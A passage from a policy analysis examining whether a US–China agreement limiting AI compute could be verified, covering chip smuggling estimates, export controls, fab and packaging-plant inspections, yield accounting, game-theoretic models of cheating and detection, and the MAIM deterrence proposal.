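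Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging narrows the range, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the published range. Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent of Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for the black-market calculation. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the same earlier work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. None of these totals includes chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

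The width of this range is a problem for a verification regime built on import records. Its low and high ends differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much compute as China had bought legally and made at home combined. An agreement with that much uncertainty in its baseline could not rule out a hidden stock of 50,000 chips, or even 500,000, however few factories China had.

One of the two big cases shows where sales records fail. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its data centers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia then stopped selling to the company.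 Huang said he had seen no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. But he also said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia knows how many processors it shipped, so it knows that about 50,000 are unaccounted for, and a cautious verifier could assume that all of them are in China. If an unmonitored fab made 50,000 extra chips, however, no one's records would show a discrepancy. A worldwide registry backed by inspections could therefore shrink the smuggling problem over time, but it would have to cover contract manufacturers such as TSMC as well as American brands, since Huawei's stockpiled silicon came from TSMC.

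### Selling chips so that China builds fewer

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in Huawei. Huawei sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, which would help it sell data center chips there once they were nearly as good as American ones. Brookings would therefore let the American companies Nvidia and AMD sell China chips that are highly capable but not the best.

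The argument was about the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to fall just below the limits the Biden administration had set. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised American investors, and in April the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the H20. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion. In July, after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses. By then, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI estimates were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

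Every H20 sold in place of a Huawei chip would help a verifier, because Nvidia would have a record of it. But H20 sales may not displace any Huawei chips. Chinese AI companies have far less computing power than they want, so they could buy every American chip on offer and every Huawei chip as well. IFP objects that these sales also take scarce chips away from American users. And the Chinese government can make companies buy domestic chips even when better foreign ones are available.

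That is roughly what happened. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, hidden functions that would let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In August, officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Beijing later restricted imports. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the more powerful H200 under license, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion from China last quarter.

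Defenders of sales could answer that the test came too late, because Washington had just cut off H20 sales for three months and Beijing had good reason to expect another cutoff. That is fair, but it means the policy works only if the seller can promise steady supply, and Congress is moving toward tighter restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills attached to the defense package with the MATCH Act, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

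### Verification features and back doors

The summons is a warning for any plan to put verification features inside chips. No public evidence showed that the H20 had a back door, and Beijing may have wanted to help Huawei or gain leverage in trade talks. But the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and the first version of the Chip Security Act had appeared that May. A chip that proves its location to an inspector also reveals it to whoever runs the system, so for Beijing, whether the feature is a verification tool or a back door depends mostly on who controls it.

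The Chip Security Act, the other bill in the defense package, would do little to reassure China. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to detect when advanced chips shipped abroad are diverted. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version lets the department choose among methods, including location checks and "periodic" audits, and that smugglers could move chips before an audit they knew was coming. Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track processors for American government audits.

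These measures cover exports, so they would give China no information about chips in American data centers. They may also be self-defeating, because the more data American chips send to Washington, the stronger Beijing's case for buying Huawei chips, which send it none. Any tracking system would then cover a smaller share of Chinese compute.

A feature that both governments designed and built into both countries' chips would answer part of the objection. Each side would still want to take the other's chips apart to look for hidden functions, and it is hard to prove that a processor with tens of billions of transistors has none. The low-tech method that Scher and Thiergart describe, counting chips by hand and leaving cameras behind, avoids this problem but requires much more access to data centers.

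### Whether China would agree to stay dependent

Unlike export controls, a compute agreement requires China's consent. Inspectors would have to enter Chinese data centers to establish a baseline count of chips, including smuggled ones, and China would have to declare what its existing fabs make. Supporters of denying China foreign chips and tools therefore need to explain why Beijing would cooperate with a system that works only while China cannot make its own.

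IFP argues that a larger lead would give Washington more to bargain with. It would also give American companies room to spend computing power on safety, a benefit that does not depend on what China does. But to use its leverage, Washington would usually have to offer to relax the pressure. If it traded away the equipment controls for inspections, Chinese production would grow, and the registry would cover less of China's compute each year. If it kept the controls to protect the registry, it would have to find something else to offer. The MATCH Act would make such a trade even harder because, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out, it would write into law restrictions that an administration can now change at will.

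China's recent choices suggest that it would refuse an agreement based on dependence. It turned down H20s that its companies wanted, although this somewhat hurt its own AI developers, and it has kept spending on domestic tools. Under such an agreement, Washington could punish a suspected violation by stopping shipments, while China could respond only outside the agreement. Washington could also stop shipments for reasons unrelated to compliance, as it did with the H20. China would therefore have good reason to build its own factories in case shipments stopped, even if it meant to keep its promises.

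Better terms might persuade China to remain dependent. The United States could guarantee it a fixed supply of chips, and China would cap its own chip production in return. The supplied chips would be listed in a registry that both governments could read and that also covered the chips in American data centers. Beijing would gain an assured supply, which neither denial nor ordinary sales offer, provided that Congress could not cancel it. But verifying the production cap would require inspectors inside Chinese fabs.

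## The case for inspecting the factories

Supporters of factory inspection think inspectors could count Chinese chip production independently. A chip factory is a large, fixed building whose machines log their activity. Its chips must also pass through several other plants before anyone can use them, so inspectors could count them at several points.

Scher and Thiergart propose that governments register the key plants in the supply chain and require companies to document every transfer of parts and chips. Inspectors would visit the fabs to check capacity, audit inventories, interview staff and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 fabs worldwide make cutting-edge AI chips, and they rate fab inspections as highly feasible within a year. That rating means only that they know of no major technical obstacle, and it assumes governments are as determined as the United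 States was after the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of their ratings.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists local manufacture as one way to evade checks based on customs data, and proposes chip factory inspections that would prevent this evasion. Baker and colleagues propose verifying the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction.

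These proposals share some authors. Aaron Scher also helped write the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and Peter Barnett worked on both that draft and *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The proposals also don't set out a procedure. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking production to future work, and the draft treaty leaves them to an unwritten annex. The missing steps have to be worked out from how chip plants run.

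### Following a chip from wafer to data center

Each country would first list its factories that make processors or HBM, package chips or assemble servers, and inspectors would compare the list with equipment sales and satellite images. Intelligence agencies would be responsible for finding any plant that a country left off the list. On a first visit, inspectors would check whether the claimed capacity fits the machines on the floor. A fab that starts 240,000 wafers of 7-nanometer chips a year needs at least nine immersion lithography machines running nonstop, according to the American Enterprise Institute's figures. If inspectors found 15, they would ask what the other six had been used for.

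Counting wafers is fairly simple. They travel through a factory in sealed pods of up to 25, and the factory's software logs each pod at each machine. Inspectors could count the pods themselves and check the total against purchases of blank wafers and the exposure counters on the lithography machines. A company that falsified its records would have to make all of these agree. Many factories also make phone processors, but inspectors could tell the wafers apart by eye, because a wafer holds about 80 large AI processors or several hundred phone chips.

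Yield is harder to measure. At the end of the line, a machine touches probes to each die, runs a test program and records a pass or a fail. The share that passes keeps changing, because a new process starts with a low yield that climbs over months, and one faulty machine can spoil a whole batch. Chipmakers also sell partly defective processors with the bad sections switched off, so the number of "working" dies depends on how many defects the company accepts. Inspectors would have to choose the wafers, watch the tests and come back regularly.

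The packaging plant joins processors to high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors there can compare two counts that come from different factories and usually from different companies. If the fab declares enough dies for 100,000 chips but the packaging plant has received enough memory for 110,000, inspectors need an explanation for the difference.

Each finished chip then needs a unique identifier. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers will not stop a determined state, because the same number can be printed on two chips. They suggest using a secret key inside the chip or measuring the tiny random variations unique to each piece of silicon. They expect a secure version to take one to three years. Until then, inspectors could use tamper-evident seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that drones from several countries follow chip shipments to their destination.

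The draft agreement has detailed rules for chips after they leave the factory. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to sit in a declared facility. Each country would file a register of the chips in these facilities, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. The country would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so a country could not remove working chips from the count by calling them scrap.

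Inspectors would not have to check every chip on the register. Suppose it lists a million chips, and the country has secretly moved 50,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips picked at random from the register, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing, provided the country cannot move chips around before they check. But sampling the register cannot reveal chips that were never on it, so only the count at the factory can show that the register is complete.

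### What a small error in yield can hide

Suppose a big fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 80 large dies. Its true yield is 42 percent, but it declares 40 percent. Each finished chip uses two dies and eight stacks of HBM. All these numbers are invented.

| Per year | As declared (40%) | In fact (42%) | Uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 240,000 | 240,000 | 0 |
| Dies on those wafers | 19.2 million | 19.2 million | 0 |
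| Working dies | 7.68 million | 8.064 million | 384,000 |
| Two-die chips | 3.84 million | 4.032 million | 192,000 |
| HBM stacks needed | 30.72 million | 32.256 million | 1.536 million |

Even if the inspectors count wafers perfectly, the country can still hide 192,000 chips a year, nearly four times the 50,000 that an agreement might treat as dangerous. The error is smaller for a smaller industry. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. If it declared that many at a 40 percent yield and the true yield were 42 percent, it would have 80,000 extra dies, enough for 40,000 chips.

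Counting HBM stacks would narrow the gap, because the country would also have to hide about 1.5 million of them. Inspectors can count finished stacks when they leave one plant and again when they arrive at another. If inspectors could account for all but 1 percent of the declared 30.72 million stacks, the missing memory would be enough for at most 38,400 chips, a fifth of the original gap. This works best when the memory comes from abroad and the seller has its own records. A Chinese HBM maker could misreport its own yield, so inspectors would need to be in that plant too. The country could also store the spare dies until it found memory for them, or pair them with slower memory and accept worse chips.

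Inspectors could also measure the yield themselves. If dies failed independently, testing about 6,500 of them would distinguish a yield of 42 percent from one of 40 percent with 95 percent confidence. That is 82 wafers out of 240,000. Real failures cluster, so the sample would have to be several times larger, but it would still be a tiny share of production.

Better still, inspectors could take custody of the rejected dies. At the declared yield, the fab should produce 11.52 million failed dies in the year. If it has secretly shipped 384,000 good dies that it reported as failures, the pile of rejects will be short by that number. If those good dies are still in the pile, they make up one in 30 of it, and retesting 100 dies at random has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. Counting and then destroying the rejects would let inspectors check the yield against a physical inventory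 instead of relying on the company's figure.

However, the company writes the test program and could rig it to fail good dies both times. Inspectors would therefore need their own test, and they would have to know a fair amount about the chip to write it.

Honest fabs would also produce discrepancies, because yields fluctuate and people miscount. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in one place, and a temporary pause. An agreement would need similar steps, because otherwise a month of low yields could cause a diplomatic crisis.

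### The production rules in the draft agreement

Article VI of the draft agreement is the most developed attempt to write factory monitoring into a treaty. It would cover every plant that makes or could make AI chips, along with key inputs. Monitoring would include high-bandwidth memory, processors, testing, packaging and assembly. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspectors. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the technical body, and either member could veto its decisions.

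The draft's halt on unmonitored production would also cover plants where monitoring is feasible but has not started, and it would last until the technical body declared the monitoring acceptable. A government that stalled would have to leave its plant idle, whereas in most inspection regimes it could keep producing while the two sides argued. Either country could veto the restart, so the rival would have to be satisfied too. The same rule would apply to a fab in Arizona. If both countries followed it, no uninspected fab would be producing an unknown number of chips.

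Checking compliance with the halt is harder. A fab that makes AI processors can often make phone chips on the same machines, and Article VI would let it keep making those. The halt would have been imposed because inspectors lacked access, and they would need much the same access to confirm that the fab was making only phone chips. According to the draft's notes, even the fallback option of a total ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring of the plants. Satellites could confirm a halt only if the whole plant shut down and went cold, and few governments would close a factory that also supplies their phone makers.

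Under Article VI, sales of chips between members have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment, even inside one country, need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The notes explain that AI chips last only a few years, whereas a country that joined, built up its factories and then left could make chips for many years. The council could also cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

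The equipment rule has the same terms for both countries but would affect them very unequally, because China is still trying to catch up. Washington would have to approve a Chinese toolmaker's sale to SMIC, and Beijing would have to approve an American toolmaker's sale to Intel. Another article restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, which would hold Chinese fabs at about their present level, behind Taiwan's. China might accept that if its leaders feared superintelligence as much as the drafters do. Otherwise, it looks a lot like the permanent second place that Salib expects Beijing to refuse.

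The draft's case for monitoring rests largely on how few plants there are. Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants, and two or three companies dominate HBM. A shorter, earlier version of the notes, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made this argument without mentioning Chinese production. The later text adds that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips" but still describes monitoring as quite feasible. The plants in that supply chain would be the hardest to monitor under a US–China agreement, and the notes do not examine how they affect the argument.

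### Trade secrets and military chips

Chip companies would first object that inspectors might learn how their chips are made. The temperatures, gases and timings of a modern process take years to work out, and a rival who saw them could save much of that time.

Most of those secrets are irrelevant to the count. An inspector who counts pods, stacks and rejects does not need the recipe for an etching step, and a company can cover its screens and machines during a visit. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, the host's people accompany inspectors at all times. They also propose limiting staff interviews to an agreed list of subjects. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives designers guidelines for making nuclear facilities easier to inspect, and the two sides could do the same for new fabs, for example by building in counting stations well away from the sensitive machines.

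Yield is the exception, because anyone who knows how many dies went in and how many good ones came out can calculate it. Competitors could use it to work out what a chip costs to make, and in SMIC's case Washington could also use it to judge how well the equipment controls are working.

Baker and colleagues describe a possible way around this for AI models, which are even more secret. Both sides would secure a small group of computers that could take in a lot of information but release only a verdict. At a fab, the computers would take in the wafer, reject and packaging counts and report only whether they balanced. Much of the technology for AI models has yet to be built or tested, but adding up factory counts is far simpler. The hard part would be trusting the sensors that supplied the counts. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, identical devices with no internet connection that both sides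 have taken apart and examined.

Inspectors from a third country would also have less reason to steal, which would reassure companies. Baker and colleagues caution that an outside body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

Secrets are harder to protect in military production, because the government wants to hide the chips themselves as well as how they are made. The Pentagon has a Trusted Foundry Program for its own chips and would not want Chinese inspectors near it. The draft agreement lets sensitive data centers replace some visits by foreign inspectors with automated monitoring, and negotiators could extend that to fabs. Inspectors would only need to confirm that a military chip is too small, or has too little fast memory,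 to be a large AI processor. They could check this by measuring the die and seeing how much fast memory is attached to it at the packaging plant, without needing to know what the chip does.

Exempting a whole fab on military grounds, however, would create an obvious place to hide production. A government that wanted to protect its military chips would have to make them in a separate building from its AI chips or let inspectors count everything that left the fab.

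### Chips designed by a rival

American inspectors might count every Huawei chip correctly and still not know what the chips could do. If Huawei declared a chip at half its real speed, the inspectors would miss half the computing power. Chinese inspectors would have the same worry about Nvidia. A designer could also build in a way to switch off a verification feature. The count would still be accurate in either case, because the inspectors' seals and cameras do not depend on the chip's own circuits.

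Inspectors can test a chip's speed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with known ones, which gives an approximate answer, or taking apart a random sample for an exact one. Laboratories already take chips apart when they investigate failures or patent disputes. They strip the chip one layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which lets them count the arithmetic units. The process is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometers wide. Inspectors could speed it up by stripping many copies of the chip at once, each to a different depth, though this would require a lot of equipment and destroy many chips. They would also need the designer to disclose the intended layout for comparison, which raises the trade-secret objection again.

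Employees who could report a hidden function may, in some cases, be a better safeguard than examining chips under a microscope. To add a hidden function to an existing chip, a company has to change the chip's masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that such a change normally needs several layers of approval, leaves a paper trail and is known to many employees. This is only one person's account of normal practice, and Baker and colleagues recognize that a government running a secret program could limit the knowledge to a small group it had vetted. A Chinese engineer who reported the program would also be taking an enormous risk.

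### Chips made before the agreement

Factory monitoring gives no information about chips that left the factory before inspectors arrived. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips already exist without any central record of where they are.

The draft agreement would give each country 120 days to find its existing chips, list them and gather them into declared facilities. To find the chips, governments can order owners to report, go through distributors' sales records and question the technicians who build data centers. According to the draft, sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably be hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000. Detection is uncertain at 1,000 and would probably be quite difficult below 100. A country that wanted to keep back 50,000 chips could put them in 50 buildings of 1,000 each. The draft itself says the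 search may not be enough if a government sets out to undermine it.

Uncertainty about smuggled chips may be a bigger problem than cheating on yield in an agreement's early years. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China spans a range of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If each hidden chip in the yield example were equal to one H100, the fab would have to cheat for nearly seven years to hide that many.

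The draft argues that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their number, not their share of the total. The danger would therefore remain even if new production soon dwarfed the old stock, as some supporters of monitoring might answer. The draft also cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 50,000 hidden chips could do in two years what would take 450,000 today. The draft's restrictions on AI research are partly meant to stop this decline, but a secret project with hidden chips could also do secret research.

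Inspectors in the factories could recover part of the baseline. Baker and colleagues call existing chips a challenge but think many of their owners and locations could perhaps be verified in retrospect. Inspectors could roughly estimate a fab's past output from its old wafer purchases, test records and exposure counters, and use ASML's service records to check whether anyone had altered the counters. Monitoring the packaging plants would also catch unfinished old stock, such as any TSMC dies left in Huawei's stockpile. Factory inspections would still miss finished chips in warehouses and smuggled chips, which never passed through a Chinese fab.

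### Plants that run on restricted machines

China would have a reason to refuse inspectors even if it were hiding no chips. Its most advanced fabs run on foreign machines that the United States is trying to cut off. An inspector would see which machines a fab has, which steps depend on them, where the spare parts come from and how far Chinese replacements have progressed. American officials could use this information to write the next round of export controls, a plausible risk with the MATCH Act before Congress.

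Third-country inspectors who reported only totals would protect China better than a rule against using inspection findings for export controls. Under such a rule, US officials would still remember what they had read, and China could not tell whether a new restriction came from an inspector's report or from a spy.

Inspectors could instead stay out of the clean room and work at the exits, as American and Soviet inspectors once did at missile factories. They would count blank wafers going in and dies, good and bad, coming out. This would keep China's machines out of sight, but inspectors could no longer read the exposure counters or watch the yield tests. Chips are also much easier to hide than missiles. The missile inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, whereas the 384,000 uncounted dies in the yield example would fill 4,800 wafers, or 192 pods, which would fit in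 a single truck. Inspectors would have to search everything that left a busy factory, every day.

Washington could instead allow servicing of chipmaking machines in exchange for inspections. A Chinese fab that admitted inspectors would get licensed parts and regular visits from ASML's engineers, and would lose both if it shut the inspectors out. This would give China a reason to accept inspections, but the United States would be helping to maintain the plants it has spent years trying to hold back.

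## The case that mutual unverifiability puts the two sides on equal terms

A third answer to the pessimistic case is that both countries face the same problem. Without inspectors, China could not verify American compliance either, because export records leave out American data centers and Chinese intelligence might miss a classified project. Each country wants inspection access that the other controls, so they could trade it. Otherwise, they could settle for limits that would still be worth having if one side cheated a little.

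Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. Its parts come from separate work on bargaining, inspection and deterrence, and research on verification has mostly not addressed the question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, acknowledges that it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what responses to violations would deter them.

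Even if neither country can be certified, the two may not be on equal terms, because one may be much easier to spy on. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) suggests that Chinese intelligence has the easier job. American AI labs have lax security, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state that can watch its citizens with few restrictions. Chinese companies do publish more of their models, which helps outsiders judge the models but not count the chips.

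### When cheating pays

A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose a government that cheats gains *g* if it goes undetected and loses *p* if its rival catches it, which happens with probability *d*. If complying is worth zero, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)*g* − *dp* on average, so it is worse than complying when *d* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *p*). With a gain of 3 and a loss of 6, the threshold is one third. The detection rates below are invented.

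| Chance of catching China | Chance of catching the US | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Cheats | Cheats |
| 20% | 50% | Cheats | Complies |
| 40% | 80% | Complies | Complies |

In the first row, the two countries are equal, and each expects to gain 1.2 by cheating. In the second, the United States would keep its promise, but it has no reason to sign because it can work out that China would not. In the third, the countries are as unequal as many critics fear, yet the agreement holds. Whether an agreement holds depends on whether each country's chance of getting caught is above the threshold, so equality does not help if both chances are below it.

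The argument from mutual unverifiability therefore needs both countries to be hard to certify as compliant but still fairly likely to get caught if they cheat. Both can be true because deterring a violation takes a much lower chance of detection than ruling one out. Suppose a verifier puts the chance of a hidden stock at 50 percent, and its search would find such a stock one time in three. If the search finds nothing, the verifier should still put the chance at 40 percent. To get that down to 10 percent, it would need a search that finds hidden stocks 89 percent of the time. The verifier could also reason that a rational government would not cheat at these odds, but that relies on its guesses about *g* and *p*. A Chinese leader who valued a secret lead at 6 instead of 3 would cheat unless the chance of detection were above one half.

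In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works through a fuller version in which a leader and a follower agree to pause frontier AI. In his example, each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country scores 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time. Successful cheating therefore adds 0.7 and getting caught subtracts 1.5, which gives a threshold of about 32 percent by the formula above. Gan notes that at this level a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. He chose the payoffs for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts.

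Gan also considers the cost of monitoring. Neither government will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause, so monitoring good enough to deter cheating may be too expensive. The cost rises over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner, leaving monitors less time to detect it. In the example, a follower needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it starts at once, but only 5.74 months if it starts two years in. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries will pay. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development, that point comes after 10.9 months.

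Greater equality in compute makes this problem worse. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove much of the time pressure, but the two sides would then have to verify the freeze.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

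Gan measures the burden of monitoring in resources. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the more serious burden is usually military. They set out to explain why arms control agreements are rare even though arms races are expensive. Fear of cheating should not be enough to prevent agreements, they reason, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it.

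They argue that inspectors who can tell whether a state is arming also learn other things, such as where its defenses are weak. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to make cheating not worth the risk, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the minimum access needed to deter cheating is higher than the maximum the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

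Suppose American intelligence alone would catch Chinese cheating 20 percent of the time, and the threshold is one third. Inspectors would have to raise the detection rate by at least 13 points. If China could safely allow only enough access to raise it to 30 percent, the two sides could not agree on any inspection plan. If a better design let China safely allow enough access to raise it to 45 percent, they could agree on any plan that produced a rate between 33 and 45 percent, without either government changing its mind about the other's honesty.

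Coe and Vaynman prove that without the security problem, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They then trace the problem in negotiations with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Talks often failed in these cases, so the selection favors the theory, but it also includes agreements that succeeded when states could verify them by spying alone or found safer ways to inspect.

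Coe and Vaynman's main model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. They show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both may arm. Mutual unverifiability therefore does not solve the problem, because each country needs its own workable range of access.

The two ranges are unlikely to match. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for a closed state, where visitors may learn about the economy, corruption or dissent as well as weapons. A country with a free press and privately run sites has already revealed much of this. This suggests that China would lose more than the United States from the same visit to a chip factory. American AI labs may be the exception, since Daley points out that a monitor checking a training run could learn how a lab organizes its most valuable industrial process, and the leader in AI has more to lose from that.

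### A weaker party with something to hide

States hide weakness as well as strength. Britain resisted inspection in the early 1930s partly because it would have revealed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

China could be in a similar position. Suppose foreign analysts believe its fabs make a million AI chips a year, but the true number is 600,000. An accurate count would reassure Washington that China had no large hidden stock. But it would also show that the equipment controls were working, and it would weaken China's bargaining position in trade talks. China could therefore have good reason to refuse inspection even if it were hiding no chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* mentions more generally that inspection might expose a state's bluff about its power.

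China might also refuse if it were stronger than outsiders thought. AI Frontiers expects Beijing to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. If China would refuse in either case, Washington could learn little from its refusal. American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but Saddam Hussein was largely protecting himself from an American campaign to overthrow him.

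Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a government's failure to cooperate after signing as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can. A government that accepted this rule would know in advance what the inspections would reveal. The rule might also deter a weak government that would otherwise have complied.

Better espionage could make inspections easier to accept. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that if American intelligence already knew everything an inspector might notice by accident, the visit would expose no further Chinese secrets. Daley describes how AI tools could have the opposite effect. They can combine routine compliance records with satellite images, power use and hiring data to work out a lab's schedule or how reliable a country's chips are. A government deciding what to hand over therefore has to consider what its rival's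 future tools could learn from the data. It will probably hand over less, the rival will be less sure that it is complying and will demand more, and the two may end up further from agreement than when they started.

### Trading access

Equal numbers of visits would not make the exchange fair, because the United States most needs a chip count from Chinese fabs and China most needs one from American data centers. A sensible trade might send American inspectors to Chinese packaging plants and Chinese inspectors to American data centers. Each side would get the count it lacks but would have to open a place it especially wants to protect.

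Negotiators can try to make each visit less revealing. Coe and Vaynman recount that in the 1980s American officials dropped a plan for inspections anywhere at any time in favor of access to one Soviet missile plant. The officials also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing how the other missiles worked. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls "filterability," meaning that the inspected state should be able to check exactly what information has left the site. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would hold up against a state adversary. Trusted electronics would help, but *If you can't trust then verify* notes that decades of arms control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides would trust.

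Compensation could help if China gives up more in an inspection than it gets back. Suppose American inspectors and spies together could catch Chinese cheating only 20 percent of the time, with *g* still 3 and *p* still 6. Washington could offer a continuing benefit, such as licensed chips or trade concessions, that would stop if it caught China cheating. To make compliance the better choice, the benefit would have to be worth more than 6 to China, twice what it would gain by cheating. An up-front payment might persuade China to sign but would give it no reason to comply afterward.

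In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can offer at most what the agreement saves it compared with an arms race, which limits such payments. Payments also do little about the security problem. China would still worry that Washington might use what inspectors learned against it, and Washington could also break its promise to pay.

The United States could also offer reassurance in exchange for access to fabs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how it might commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. This would address a fear that China would still have even if it could count every American chip. But an aggressive American government could make the same promise and break it once it had an overwhelming advantage, and a sincere government could change its aims or lose an election. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance is more achievable,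 because China may not be certain that such an advantage is possible or that Washington would abuse it. A drawback of this exchange is that inspectors would start learning on their first visit, while China would find out only much later whether the promise was reliable.

### Limits that survive some cheating

A looser limit makes cheating less valuable, for both nuclear weapons and chips. Coe and Vaynman expect a cap of one hundred bombs to need less monitoring than a ban. If a generous cap on chips cut the gain from cheating from 3 to 1, the detection threshold would fall from one third to one seventh, and a 20 percent chance of detection would be enough.

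That assumes the loss from getting caught stays at 6. Part of that loss is the agreement itself, and a looser agreement is worth less to everyone. If *p* fell to 2, the threshold would be back at one third. Looser limits therefore help only where they reduce the temptation to cheat more than they reduce the value of the agreement. They would not satisfy anyone who thinks a secret project with 50,000 chips is dangerous no matter how many chips its rival has.

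Daley proposes a less demanding agreement. Each country would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to cap its AI capabilities. A government could do openly most of what it might otherwise do in secret, so it would have less to gain from hiding. The agreement makes sense only if both sides value being warned more than being able to surprise the other. Daley expects they will, as long as neither thinks a short lead would become permanent. If a large lead could be decisive, the country that was behind might welcome the warning, but the leader would have little reason to give it, so the United States would be the more reluctant party.

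Some commitments do not need verification. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* observes that in the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, neither country's policy depended on the other's. Each would have wanted to keep that promise anyway, so *g* was zero or less. A limit on compute is different because it stops each country from doing something it wants to.

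R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* objects that when cheating is hard to detect, an agreement constrains the honest party and gives the defector an edge. In the model, this is true when the detection rate is below the threshold. R Street also says that a compliant AI research program looks the same as one that breaks the rules. This point, like Dodge and Hochberg's about software, matters much less for a limit on chips.

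### Deterrence without certification

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an approach that does not require an agreed inspection system. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed it earlier that year. If one country seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and strikes on data centers if necessary. Knowing this, no country would try. Each would rely mainly on its own intelligence, and would need to find only a project big enough to be a threat rather than account for every chip.

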